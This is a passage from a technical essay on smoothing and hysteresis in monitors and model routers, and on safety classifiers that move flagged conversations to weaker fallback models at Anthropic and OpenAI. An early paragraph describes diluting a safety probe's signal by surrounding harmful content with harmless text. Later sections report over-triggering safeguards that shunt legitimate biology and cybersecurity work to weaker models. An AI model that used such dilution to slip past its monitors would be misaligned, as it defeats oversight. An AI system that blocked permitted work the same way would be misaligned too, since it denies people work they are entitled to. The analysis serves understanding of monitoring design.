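Smoothing suppresses brief signals, whether false or real. If a real event raises the score for only three steps, a 16-step moving average rises 19% of the way to the new level and an exponential average with γ = 0.1 rises 27%, so neither reaches a threshold set halfway. A rule that requires four flags in a row can't detect the event. This matters for an agent that might run one destructive command among hundreds of harmless ones. Lowering the threshold would catch more short events but also let through more false peaks.

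Counting flags also treats a score barely above the threshold the same as one near certainty. Sequential tests, which some monitors apply to an agent's run, instead add up the strength of the evidence and can stop early when it is overwhelming.

An attacker who knows about the smoothing could try to dilute the signal by surrounding harmful content with harmless text, as He and colleagues warn. If every high-scoring token came with three low-scoring ones, a long moving average would rise only a quarter of the way from the low score to the high one, and no two flagged tokens would be consecutive. This may be hard in practice, because a probe's score at each token reflects the text before it and may stay high through the harmless text. He and colleagues did not test attackers who adapted to their probe.

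Averaging doesn't remove an error that stays the same from step to step. If a judge's scores are all too high by b, their average is also too high by b. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a harmless discussion between chemists scores 0.6 at every token. An exponential moving average that starts at zero with γ = 0.1 crosses the threshold after 18 tokens, so smoothing only delays the false alarm. He and colleagues found that their probe still did worse on long professional conversations full of technical terms, where the evidence looked consistent because the whole conversation was about a sensitive subject. They suggest combining the scores of individual segments with a model of the whole conversation.

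## Hysteresis and minimum stays, and how model routers use them

Smoothing does little to prevent repeated switching when a score stays close to its threshold, because the average is also close and small changes still move it across. Hysteresis reduces this switching by requiring more evidence to change state than to stay in it. A minimum stay, or dwell time, prevents any new switch for a set period after the last one. Both make a system slower to correct a wrong choice.

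### Margins and minimum stays

The usual form of hysteresis has a lower threshold L and an upper threshold H:

v(t) = 1 if s(t) ≥ H;
v(t) = 0 if s(t) ≤ L;
v(t) = v(t−1) if s(t) is between them.

Deadbands in plant alarm systems use hysteresis. Suppose normally distributed noise moves a score around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, independently at each step. With a single threshold at 0.5, the verdict flips at half of the steps on average. With thresholds at 0.4 and 0.6, a high verdict flips only when the score falls below 0.4, and a low one only when it rises above 0.6. Both thresholds are two standard deviations from 0.5, so the probability of a flip at each step is 2.3%, or about once in 44 steps.

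Unlike averaging, hysteresis does not delay the response to a large jump, because a score that rises from 0.2 to 0.9 crosses the upper threshold at once. But a slow rise takes longer to register, and a real event that lifts the score only to 0.55 goes undetected. Hysteresis can also prolong a false alarm. If a harmless scene normally scores 0.45 and one bad frame pushes the score to 0.7, the alarm stays on until the score drops to 0.4. With a single threshold at 0.5, the alarm would have cleared at the next frame.

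For a choice among several options, such as controllers or language models, the equivalent is a margin. If option i is in use and u is the estimated value of each option, the system switches to option j only if

u_j(t) ≥ u_i(t) + h.

With two options, this amounts to two thresholds, at −h and h, on the difference between their values.

A dwell time D limits the number of switches however much the scores fluctuate. A period of length T can contain at most 1 + T/D switches, so a ten-second dwell time allows no more than seven switches a minute. The drawback is that a system that has just switched wrongly must wait the full ten seconds before correcting the mistake.

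### How switching can make stable controllers unstable

Control engineers have studied switching for decades, because a machine may need different controllers in different conditions. They call a controller stable if it brings the system back to rest when used alone. But switching between two stable controllers can drive the system further and further from rest.

For example, suppose two numbers (x, y) describe the system, with (0, 0) as the state of rest. At each step, controller A replaces (x, y) with (2y, 0), and controller B replaces it with (0, 2x). Either one alone reaches rest within two steps. From (1, 0), B gives (0, 2) and then (0, 0). But if the system alternates between B and A, it goes from (1, 0) to (0, 2), (4, 0), (0, 8) and (16, 0), and keeps growing. Each controller doubles a number on its first step and clears it on its second, and the system always switches before the second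 step. A minimum stay of two steps prevents this growth because it lets the first controller bring the system to rest.

A fixed minimum stay is stricter than it needs to be, since an occasional quick switch does little harm. In 1999 Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, replaced it with a limit on the average. If N is the number of switches between times t₀ and t, the limit is

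N ≤ N₀ + (t − t₀)/τ.

Here τ is the average dwell time, not the score threshold of earlier formulas. The chatter bound, N₀, allows a few switches in quick succession. Hespanha and Morse proved that switching among stable linear controllers is safe for any N₀ if τ is long enough.

How long is enough depends on two properties of the controllers. Each has a Lyapunov function V, a measure of the system's distance from rest that shrinks while that controller is in charge. The symbol λ is the rate of shrinkage, so that V falls at least as fast as e^(−λt). The controllers may measure distance differently, and μ is the largest factor by which the measured distance can grow when one takes over from another. After a time T with N switches,

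V(T) ≤ μᴺ e^(−λT) V(0) ≤ μ^(N₀) e^((ln(μ)/τ − λ)T) V(0).

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero if τ > ln(μ)/λ.

If μ = 4 and λ = 0.5 per second, the average time between switches must exceed 1.386/0.5, or about 2.8 seconds, to guarantee stability. With an average of four seconds, the bound shrinks by about 14% a second. A burst of three extra switches multiplies it by 4³ = 64, which takes about 27 seconds to wear off. A system that switches more often may still be stable, because the calculation assumes the worst possible growth at every switch.

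Hysteresis can produce this kind of slow switching without a timer. Hespanha and Morse analysed a supervisor that keeps a running total of each candidate controller's prediction errors, with old errors fading at a rate f. It switches only if the best candidate's total, multiplied by 1 + h, is still no larger than the current one's. With h = 0.5, the new total must be at most two thirds of the old. For m candidates, the average dwell time is then at least

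ln(1 + h)/(mf),

or about four seconds for two candidates, h = 0.5 and f = 0.05 per second. Earlier proofs had relied on the switching eventually coming to an end, which constant noise can prevent. A forced stay also has a danger that hysteresis avoids. In some nonlinear systems, the wrong controller can send the state off to infinity before the timer runs out.

No comparable guarantee exists for language models. The proof requires a measure of distance from the goal that falls at a known rate while one model is working and rises by at most a known factor when another takes over. Nobody has such a measure for a half-written program or a conversation about a tax return. Without values for μ and λ, the designer of a router can't calculate a figure like the 2.8 seconds and has to find a suitable margin or minimum stay by experiment.

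### How often routers change their choice

Researchers usually measure a router's flip rate by rewording a request and checking whether it still goes to the same model. Huot, Kaisers and Lapata (2026), in *When is Routing Meaningful?*, did this with five kinds of change, from typing errors to full paraphrases and added irrelevant text. One of their routers was a language model that read descriptions of the available models and picked one. On a benchmark with 11 models, it sent only 59% to 62% of the reworded requests to the same model as the original, compared with the 9% expected from random choice. Typing errors changed its choice about as often as full paraphrases did.

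The share of unchanged choices also depended on the models, rising to between 66% and 74% with a smaller set selected so that the models' strengths differed as much as possible. But when Huot and colleagues gave artificial specialists to routers that chose the model that had done best on similar past requests, accuracy rose sharply on the original requests and fell almost to the level of random choice on reworded ones. Each specialist was always right on its own subject and always wrong elsewhere, so a changed choice reduced accuracy far more than it would between real models.

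Bao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *OrcaRouter*, describe a commercial router that predicts a reward for each of ten models, based on answer quality and cost, and picks the model with the highest. Paraphrasing the input changed the pick in 16.7% of cases, largely because the top predictions were so close together. To reduce these changes, they added a rule that if the top two predictions are within 0.02 of each other, the router picks whichever of the two models had the higher average reward in the training data. The rule cut the changes to 2.4% of cases but lowered the router's benchmark score, which combines accuracy and cost, by about 0.86 points.

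That rule favours a fixed default rather than the previous choice, so it is not strictly hysteresis. With only two models, it would move the boundary between them by 0.02, and a request near the new boundary could still flip. The large drop in flips probably came from sending many more requests to a few models that did well on average. Unlike hysteresis, a fixed default works for a request with no history. Hysteresis needs a previous choice, so it can't help when two strangers ask the same question in different words.

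The 0.86-point loss is large compared with what routing gained. The submitted version of OrcaRouter scored 72.08, while sending every request to one model, DeepSeek-chat, scored 70.31 and never flipped. If the loss comes off the submitted score, the near-tie rule gives up about half of that 1.77-point gain. Bao and colleagues treat the rule as an option for customers who value consistency more than the best possible score.

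### What a switch costs in a conversation

Changing models partway through a conversation also costs money. A language model computes intermediate results for every token in a prompt, and the provider can cache these so that the next turn only has to process the new text. A different model can't use the cached results, so it has to process the whole conversation from the start. *MultiTurnRoute* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites prices for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet of $3.00 per million ordinary input tokens and $0.30 per million cached ones.

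Suppose a conversation has reached 50,000 tokens. At those prices, rereading it with the current model costs 1.5 cents. Switching to a model with a list price of $1.00, a third as much, costs 5 cents for the first reading. If the cheaper model then gives the same 90% discount, each later turn costs 0.5 cents instead of 1.5, so it takes four more turns to recover the extra 3.5 cents, ignoring any savings on the replies. A router that switched back after two turns would lose money on both switches. Designers can therefore use prices to estimate a minimum stay even when they can't derive one from control theory.

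Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness*, build this difference into the reward for their router, DialRouter. For a history of L tokens and a new message of n tokens, the input cost is roughly

c′L + cn if the model stays the same, and
c(L + n) if it changes,

where c is the full price per token and c′ the cached price of the model that answers. (The discount applies only to whole blocks of tokens.) This assumes that a switch loses the entire discount. In practice, a model that answered an earlier turn may still have part of the conversation stored when the router returns to it. Xue and colleagues therefore keep a separate estimate for each model of how much it can reuse.

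In one test, ignoring the cache distorted a router's choices more as a conversation went on. Cost estimates that left it out were off by about 15% at the first turn and nearly 95% at the sixth. They overstated the cost of staying with the current model, which led to needless switches. On a normalised cost scale, a router that tracked the cache matched the strongest model's quality at 0.59, while an earlier router that added a fixed penalty for every switch needed 0.74. The cache does not account for the whole gap, because the two routers also used the conversation's history differently. But the new router's cost fell from 0.65 in two-turn conversations to 0.45 in those with eight or more turns, as one would expect if much of the benefit came from reused text. The test used five models from one family, and another language model graded the answers.

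### Choosing every turn, staying put, or choosing once

*Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of choosing models during a conversation, for agents that call outside tools, such as a program that looks up a share price or places an order. Per-turn routing chooses a model afresh at every turn. Sticky routing keeps the current model as long as it seems good enough. First-turn-only routing chooses a model on the first turn and never switches.

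The router is a small classifier that estimates, for each of eight models, the probability of a correct tool call. It picks the cheapest model whose probability reaches a threshold. The researchers replayed recorded conversations and calculated the cost at published prices, including the discounts for cached text.

| Policy | When the model changes | Cost compared with per-turn | Accuracy compared with per-turn |
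|---|---|---|---|
| Per-turn | Whenever another model is the cheapest likely to be right | – | – |
| Sticky | Only when the current model no longer seems likely to be right | 7.3% higher | Similar |
| First-turn-only | Never | 19% lower | 5.7 points lower |

Sticky routing probably cost more, despite the price of switching, because a conversation that once needs an expensive model then keeps it for easy steps that a cheap one could handle. Caching also cut the cost of per-turn routing by 65%, so even a router that switched freely reused a lot of stored text.

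The result is stronger evidence against this form of stickiness than against hysteresis in general. The sticky rule ignored how much a cheaper model would save. A margin that weighed this saving against the cost of rereading the history would have made the router leave the expensive model sooner. The sticky rule also had only one threshold for leaving, so the router could still switch repeatedly to and from a model whose estimated probability fluctuated around that threshold.

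First-turn-only routing eliminates flips within a conversation, but the 5.7-point loss gives an idea of how much this can hurt results when the task changes along the way. An agent that begins by looking up a company's ticker symbol may have to place an order three steps later, and the first message gives little indication of that. For a service with short, uniform conversations, a 19% saving might be worth a smaller loss.

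### Routers that learn when to switch

Developers can train a router on the outcomes of whole tasks instead of setting a margin by hand. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MTRouter*, recorded nearly 30,000 attempts at multi-step tasks, using either one model throughout or a model that changed at random from turn to turn. They used these records to train a small network that predicts a task's final score from its history so far and the model that takes the next turn. The router picks the model with the highest predicted score. The network's training target includes a penalty for errors such as invalid commands, but none for switching models.

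MTRouter nevertheless learned to switch sparingly. In ScienceWorld, a text game in which agents carry out school science experiments, it made about five switches in a successful run. Router-R1, an earlier router that uses a language model to decide, made about 20. The two differed most after errors, when MTRouter kept the same model 90% of the time, against 38% for Router-R1. MTRouter's next turn was also more likely to be free of errors. An isolated error is weak evidence that a model is unsuited to a task, so changing models after every error resembles acting on every flag from a noisy monitor.

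MTRouter also scored higher in the game, with 53.8 compared with 42.1 for Router-R1 and 48.4 for GPT-5 working alone, and it cost less than half as much as either. When the researchers hid the earlier turns from the router, its score fell to 44.6. But these results do not isolate the effect of switching less. MTRouter may have scored higher because it picked better models, and switched less only as a by-product. A direct test would force the same router to switch more or less often.

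DialRouter also considers how a choice affects the rest of the conversation. A vague answer may draw a follow-up question that a better answer would have made unnecessary. During training, a language model plays the user, and a search procedure tries different sequences of models to find those that meet most of the user's goals by the end. The router then learns to imitate these sequences, so it needs no search when in use. Zhang, Liu and colleagues report that it completed more tasks than the best single model or earlier routers. However, real users may react differently from the simulated one when the model changes partway through a conversation.

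### Blending two models instead of switching

When a router can't decide between two models, it may be able to use both. *CPR for LLMs* (Ki, Nam and colleagues, 2026) does this with a general model and a version of it trained further on mathematics or medicine. Such training often damages a model's other abilities, so the router is meant to use the specialist only where it helps. At every token, the router estimates the probability p(t) that the specialist is needed and smooths it into an exponential moving average m(t), with a weight α of 0.5 on the previous average.

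The general model chooses the token alone when m(t) is below 0.35, and the specialist does when it is above 0.65. In between, the system mixes the two models' probabilities for the next token, giving the specialist a weight of m(t). A change in m(t) from 0.49 to 0.51 shifts the mixture by two percentage points, whereas a single threshold at 0.5 would switch models. The weight still jumps at the edges of the middle zone, but by 0.35 instead of 1.

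The table gives average scores on mathematics tests for two pairs of models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

| Setting | Mathematics score |
|---|---|
| Smoothing with α = 0.5, blending between 0.35 and 0.65 | 58.2 |
| Same, without smoothing | 56.0 |
| Same, with heavy smoothing (α = 0.9) | 46.3 |
| Single threshold at 0.5, no blending | 52.0 |
| Blending at every token | 58.1 |

Heavy smoothing was far more harmful than no smoothing. If p(t) jumps from 0 to 1, the specialist takes over completely after two tokens with α = 0.5, but only after ten with α = 0.9. In arithmetic, the token that needs a specialist may be a single digit, which the model has already written by the time the specialist takes over. Blending at every token was just as accurate as blending only in the middle zone, but it required running both models all the time. With the narrower zone, the system ran the specialist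 on about a third of the tokens and took 1.4 times as long as the specialist alone, compared with about twice as long for a system that always averaged the two models.

Blending works here because the models share a vocabulary and the operator can see their probabilities for every token. A service that sends whole requests to models from different companies has neither advantage. It could ask two models for complete replies, but it would pay for both and need another judge to pick one.

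### Whether routers do better than chance

These methods all aim to make a router's choices steadier, which helps only if the choices are good. In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial routers in 14 settings on 800 questions and tasks in August 2026. They compared each with choosing at random between Gemini 3.7 Flash and the more expensive Claude Opus 5, with the odds set so that the average cost was the same.

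No router was more accurate than the lottery. The vLLM Semantic Router came closest, at 1.0 percentage point less accurate, which is within the margin of error, and the researchers had supplied it with their own training data. OrcaRouter was 10.5 points less accurate than the lottery. The version tested here spread the requests over 96 models and keeps learning from live traffic, whereas Bao and colleagues had tested a frozen version with ten models.

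Much of the problem came from the lists of models. Gemini 3.7 Flash trailed Opus 5 by only 1.6 points and cost 96% less, so a router could gain little by choosing between them, and a longer list mostly added ways to choose badly. Even when the router had perfect information about each question's difficulty, the best list of any length beat the best pair by no more than one point. The routers were also poor at recognising hard questions. Some tended to send questions with long answers to cheaper models, although those questions were harder on average. Wang and colleagues at Fastino Labs built a router that avoided these faults, but it did no better than the lottery either.

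A lottery between two models is as unstable as a router can be, since with even odds it sends half of all repeated requests to a different model from the one before. It still matched or beat every commercial router, which suggests that flipping between two well-chosen models does little damage to the accuracy of single answers. Flipping does harm by making answers inconsistent and, in conversations, by losing context. The study covered only single requests, and Wang and colleagues warn that switching at every turn of a conversation can hurt because of the cache. An operator could avoid that loss by holding the lottery once per conversation, though Agarwal and colleagues' result for first-turn-only routing suggests that the right model may change along the way.

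### The GPT-5 router in ChatGPT

The most widely used router so far was the one OpenAI added to ChatGPT with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Until then, users had picked a model from a menu. The router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for them, based on factors such as the difficulty of the request and explicit instructions like "think hard about this". OpenAI trained it partly on signals from users, including when they switched models themselves.

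GPT-5's router failed on its first day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X the next day that the "autoswitcher" had been out of action for part of launch day, which had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". He promised to change the boundary between the models and to make it clearer which one was answering. Within a week, OpenAI had brought back a menu that let users choose between automatic, fast and thinking modes.

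The router kept making the same wrong choice rather than flickering, so hysteresis or a minimum stay would not have helped. The episode does show how hard such a fault is for users to diagnose, since they saw weak answers under a new model's name and could not tell whether the model or the router caused them.

When it worked, the router led more people to use reasoning models. Altman wrote a few days after the launch that the share of free users who used one on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%. But reasoning models take longer to reply and cost more to run. In December 2025, OpenAI removed the automatic choice for users of the free plan and of Go, its cheapest subscription, who together make up most of ChatGPT's users. They got the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected reasoning themselves, while subscribers to the more expensive plans kept the router. For most users,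 OpenAI had thus replaced a learned router with a fixed default and a manual switch. This change concerned the choice between speed and reasoning, not switches made for safety.

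## Safety classifiers that move a conversation to another model

Some services switch models for safety instead of cost. If a classifier judges that a request could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, the service can pass the request to a less capable fallback model, whose answer could do less damage. The user still gets an answer, but the conversation usually stays on the fallback long after the flagged request, so one wrong verdict can affect the rest of a task.

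Anthropic's Fable models use safety classifiers that can move a conversation to another model. Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations. Anthropic wrote in the launch announcement that it had tuned Fable's safeguards cautiously to release the model quickly, and that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests.

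### From a flagged request to a different model

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes what happens in the company's apps:

1. Classifiers check every request, together with everything else the model reads.
2. If a classifier flags the request, Anthropic reruns it on an Opus model. Offensive cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8, and biology and chemistry requests go to Opus 5.
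3. The user sees a notice about the switch, and a label on the reply names the model that wrote it.
4. The model picker stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back.

Users can turn off automatic switching, so that a flagged request pauses the conversation until they decide what to do. This suits someone at a keyboard better than an agent working overnight, which would stop.

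The newest version, Fable 5.2, sends flagged requests to the same two models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The Opus models have classifiers too. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 can pass a cybersecurity request to Opus 4.8, so a conversation that left Fable over a biology question could later move again, from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8. Anthropic blocks some requests outright, such as attempts to extract the internal reasoning of Opus 5.

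The API that developers use to build their own products does not switch models by default. A flagged request returns a successful response marked as a refusal, usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". If the developer has turned on fallback, the API retries the request on another model within the same call. Only a classifier's refusal triggers this retry, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. If the fallback model is overloaded, the developer gets the refusal.

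After a successful fallback, the interface stores the name of the model that answered and a hash of the conversation so far. It then sends later turns to that model without trying Fable first, which Anthropic calls sticky routing. The record lasts about an hour but is not guaranteed, so any later turn may go to Fable again.

### Why the fallback keeps the conversation

A latch is a state that lasts until someone or something resets it. The switch in Anthropic's apps is a latch that the user can reset. Sticky routing expires on its own, so it is closer to a dwell time of about an hour.

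Flagged text stays in the conversation, and both the language model and Fable's classifiers reread the history at every turn. In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn developers that resending the same request to Fable triggers the block again. They advise staying on the fallback model for the rest of the conversation.

The value of the latch depends on how often Fable's classifiers would flag the conversation again. Suppose that, without the latch, the service tried Fable first at every turn, and the classifiers flagged each turn independently with probability r. With r = 0.9, Fable would answer one turn in ten, and the answering model would change from one turn to the next about 18% of the time. If the conversation really was dangerous, Fable would be answering the turns that the classifiers had missed. The latch prevents both problems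 and saves the time spent on attempts that would probably fail.

With r = 0.05, however, Fable could have answered 95% of the later turns, and the latch sends nearly all of them to a weaker model for no benefit. Anthropic publishes no value for r in its developer documentation, but writes that a refused request sent back to the same model "usually earns another refusal", which suggests that r is high just after a flag. This is weaker evidence about r after the conversation has moved to another subject, when the classifier may have much more harmless text to weigh against the old request.

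The latch only sets the default model for the next turn. Users can select Fable again at any time, so stopping a determined user still depends on the classifier.

The price of switching models matters less here than it does for routers that switch to save money. Moving a conversation to a new model normally means paying to write all of it to that model's cache, at 1.25 or 2 times the ordinary input price. When Fable 5 launched, Bricken and colleagues explained that Anthropic would bill conversations moved to Opus 4.8 as if they were already cached, at a tenth of the ordinary price. Developers who write their own retry code have to claim this discount.

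### What one false flag can cost

In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions had no fallback. This figure does not give a false-positive rate, because it counts sessions instead of requests and does not separate mistaken flags from justified ones. It also does not show the effect of session length.

If 5% of sessions had a fallback, every session had 20 turns, and each turn carried the same independent risk, the classifiers would flag about one in 390 of the turns they checked (0.26%). A task of 200 turns would then have a 40% chance of at least one flag. Because a conversation stays on the fallback model after a flag, that model would answer an average of 22% of the turns in such tasks.

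In practice, the risk varies widely between tasks. A biologist or a security engineer will set off the classifiers much more often than an accountant, so most long tasks probably carry a lower risk than this and a few carry a much higher one. Flags also tend to recur while the same text stays in the context, so some of the turns that the latch sends to the fallback would have gone there anyway.

Benchmark results give a rough idea of how much capability the safeguards take away. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, also share one underlying model. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the blogger paddo (2026), reports that Anthropic's own table showed cybersecurity safeguards lowering Fable 5.1's score by 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, although the tasks were not about cybersecurity. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic lists 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science,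 against 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. This gap is smaller, but it is on a different test, so it does not prove that the safeguards have become more precise.

There is better evidence of progress in biology. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology requests blocked, including many that were almost certainly harmless, because it considered misuse potentially catastrophic and did not want to delay the model for other users. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 7 August 2026) reports that rewritten rules and a retrained classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing. Questions about symptoms or lab results should now rarely cause a switch. Anthropic still deliberately switches requests about virology, toxicology or molecular design, so many legitimate researchers remain on the weaker model.

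Cybersecurity requests seem to be harder to classify. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it had chosen a wider safety margin because of the model's greater cyber capabilities. It reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but expected the safeguards to trigger more often than those of Opus 5. A billing rule also suggests that cybersecurity is harder. Anthropic charges for certain refusals even when the model has produced no output, because some people probe the safeguards on a large scale, but it does this only in categories where it has measured few false positives. As of September 2026, those categories included biology but not cybersecurity.

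The agent can also lose part of its memory in a switch. Fable records its reasoning in separate blocks, which the Opus models that take over normally can't read, so the interface drops them and passes on only the visible conversation. If Fable spent an hour ruling out causes of a software fault and mentioned only half of them in its messages, Opus may investigate the rest again. Most of the history survives, so the loss is milder than in Tempe, where Uber's planner lost every earlier position of an object when its label changed.

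The flag can come partway through a reply. If the user is watching the reply appear, Opus continues from the text already on the screen. If the developer's program is waiting for the complete reply, the interface discards the partial one and Opus starts again. In both cases, any command that Fable had begun to issue is lost, and Opus has to write it again.

### Flags from files, and agents that work in teams

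The classifiers check files, web search results, stored memories and material from connected services as well as the user's messages, so the text that triggers a flag may not be the user's own. For instance, an agent updating a web server might open a report about a security flaw and lose access to Fable because of the report's wording. The user may not know that the agent opened the report. Because the report stays in the conversation history, it can trigger the classifier again if the user switches back to Fable.

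Agents that read many files are more likely than chatbots to have a conversation moved to another model, because each new file is another chance for the classifier's score to cross the threshold.

Many coding agents also divide their work among sub-agents, each with its own conversation. Bricken and colleagues explain that in Claude Code, only the sub-agent that receives a refusal moves to Opus, while the others stay on Fable. Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand sub-agents, according to Anthropic. If each of 1,000 sub-agents had an independent 1% chance of a false flag, about ten would move to Opus. If one flag moved the whole session instead, there would be a more than 99.99% chance that all 1,000 would move.

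Even with separate latches, a flagged sub-agent can cause the lead agent to be flagged too, because the findings it sends back may include the text that triggered the classifier. Developers also have to set up a fallback for every sub-agent, since the setting does not carry over to model calls made inside a tool. Without a fallback, a sub-agent returns only a refusal when flagged, and the lead agent might then treat the task as impossible.

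### OpenAI's checks on whole accounts

OpenAI originally moved flagged requests to a weaker model as well. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), an April blog post about OpenAI's coding agent Codex, describes classifiers that sent suspicious cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.2. If an account was flagged repeatedly, OpenAI could reroute all its requests until the restriction ended or the user joined a programme for approved security work.

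For GPT-5.6, OpenAI replaced the automatic switch with a delay. According to OpenAI's help page on the new design, a request or reply that looks risky goes through an additional automated check. While users wait, they may be able to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, which is faster but less capable. OpenAI does not switch them to it silently. If the reply passes the check, they get it from the model they chose. If not, they see a message that the content can't be shown.

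If an account sends many risky-looking requests in a short time, the larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, run the additional check on every request from that account, even one about a holiday or a spreadsheet. This extra checking can carry over between Codex and ChatGPT if the person uses the same account for both. It is temporary, but new risky activity can extend it.

OpenAI gives no fixed length for this period. To see how extensions add up, suppose that it lasts for a time D and that every risky-looking request restarts it. If such requests arrive at random at an average rate λ, the mean length of the state is

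(e^(λD) − 1)/λ.

The formula is a continuous version of the one for n flags in a row, because the state ends only after a period of length D with no requests that look risky. If D is one day, the formula gives 1.7 days for someone whose work produces one such request a day, 6.4 days for three a day and about 29 days for five. These figures are probably too high, because OpenAI may not extend the state for every such request. Even so, a security engineer whose harmless work often looks risky could spend most of their time under extra checks.

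OpenAI has stricter rules for the specialised cybersecurity models it offers to developers. According to its *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI can temporarily suspend access, normally for seven days, when suspicious activity exceeds a threshold. If the developer has not given each end user a separate identifier, OpenAI may suspend the developer's whole organisation.

| System | What starts the state | What changes | What ends it | Who is told |
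|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude apps | One flagged request | A weaker model answers | The user switches back, or the conversation ends | The user, through a notice and a label |
| Claude developer interface, with fallback on | One flagged request | A weaker model answers | About an hour passes, or the interface tries Fable again sooner | The developer's software, through the model name in each response |
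| OpenAI account checks for GPT-5.6 | Many recent risky-looking requests | A check delays every request | Recent activity falls below the limit and the period runs out | The user, while a check runs |
| OpenAI cybersecurity models for developers | Suspicious activity above a threshold | Access stops | Seven days pass, or support restores access | The developer, through an error code |

Anthropic's latch responds to a single verdict but affects only one conversation. OpenAI's account checks act only after a pattern of flags, much like a k-of-n rule, so an isolated false flag delays only one request. They can also detect someone who spreads a harmful project over many conversations, but they slow down work unrelated to the flags. For a person with a hard problem, a few seconds' delay is probably better than a weaker model, though the delays could add up for an agent that makes thousands of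 requests.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a different approach for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. When OpenAI has flagged a user as potentially high risk, the same model keeps answering but refuses a wider range of requests. This resembles hysteresis, since it takes less evidence to refuse a user who is already under suspicion. The overview does not specify how a user enters or leaves the high-risk group, or whether the user finds out. None of these OpenAI documents mentions the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. The rules for developers cover every model that OpenAI rates High or Critical for cybersecurity, so they would apply to GPT-6.2 Astra if it has the same Critical rating as GPT-6 Astra.

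### Switches that users could not see

OpenAI's rerouting first attracted attention because it happened without notice. In February 2026, the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a High rating for cybersecurity. On the afternoon of 12 February, a subscriber who had been using the model since that morning noticed that it had become slower and felt different. The subscriber turned on detailed logs, saw that GPT-5.2 was answering, and posted the logs on the forum Hacker News under the title *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). The problem later came back, even though the subscriber had verified their identity with OpenAI by then.

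A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quoted what appears to be the company's explanation. It confirms that cybersecurity checks were rerouting users and promises notifications in all versions of Codex "to make users aware", but doesn't say how many people were affected. Some users attributed the mistaken flags to a bug that OpenAI had since fixed. When it announced the verification programme, OpenAI had warned only that developers doing cybersecurity-related work might be affected while it calibrated its classifiers.

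People received weaker answers under a stronger model's name in the episode, as they did when the GPT-5 router failed in ChatGPT. By April, Codex displayed a notice when it rerouted a request, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*.

Anthropic had its own dispute in June. In the launch announcement for Fable 5, it promised to inform users whenever a request fell back to Opus, and listed three areas where this could happen: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. But the system card, a longer technical document, described a further safeguard against speeding up the development of frontier language models. The first version of this safeguard acted without notifying users. The developer guide by Bricken and colleagues, published the same day, had no refusal category for it.

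*Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, in the newsletter Interconnects, described the visible filters as frustrating but consistent with Anthropic's views, and called the additional safeguard "the damaging part of the safety story". Anthropic revised the text within two days. The 11 June changelog entry in its *System Card* (2026) notes that an earlier version of the card described the "initial version" of these safeguards. Anthropic's current help page lists frontier language-model development among the subjects that cause a visible fallback, and the developer interface has a category for it.

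A company might prefer not to tell users when a classifier moves their conversation to another model, because attackers can learn from a notice exactly which requests the classifier catches. This concern has some merit, but it applies equally to requests about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and Anthropic chose to notify users about those from the start. Without a notice, people whose harmless requests were flagged also can't report the mistake, and those reports help the company reduce false positives.

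Developers using the developer interface can still easily overlook some switches. When a model declines a request and another takes over, the response contains a marker at that point. Later turns that stay with the fallback model, called sticky turns, have no marker because no model declined them. Developers can detect these turns from the model name and the usage record, but software that checks only for markers would count the first fallback and miss all the turns that followed.

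Refusals and fallbacks can distort measurements of what a model can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) maintains Inspect, a tool for testing language models. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that a refused task normally scores zero, the same as a task the model tried and failed to solve. If a fallback is on, a tester could make the opposite error and credit Fable with work that Opus did. Inspect therefore records which model answered each request, including sticky turns, and can be set to report an error when a classifier refuses.

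## What a planner can do with a doubtful verdict

Smoothing, hysteresis and latches alter a verdict before the planner acts on it. Engineers can also change the planner so that a wrong or unstable verdict does less damage.

### Probabilities instead of labels

A label hides how sure the judge was. If a detector's probability that an object is a pedestrian slips from 0.51 to 0.49, a threshold of 0.5 turns this into a complete change of label, although the evidence has hardly moved. A planner that receives the probability p can weigh it against the cost of each mistake. If needless braking costs B and failing to brake for a real pedestrian costs C, the car should brake when

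pC > (1−p)B, which is the same as p > B/(B+C).

If missing the pedestrian is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake at any probability above 1%. If the planner received only the label "no pedestrian", the car would keep driving even at 40%. A planner with just two actions can still switch back and forth when the probability is near its threshold, so it helps to add milder actions. Easing off the accelerator does little harm if no one is there, so it makes sense at a lower probability than full braking.

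The planner can also combine the latest reading with earlier ones in a running belief. Suppose a patch of ground is either safe or unsafe for a robot to cross and does not change. One patch in a hundred is unsafe. The judge returns "unsafe" on 90% of its readings of unsafe ground and on 10% of its readings of safe ground. Bayes' rule gives

new odds = old odds × P(reading | unsafe) / P(reading | safe).

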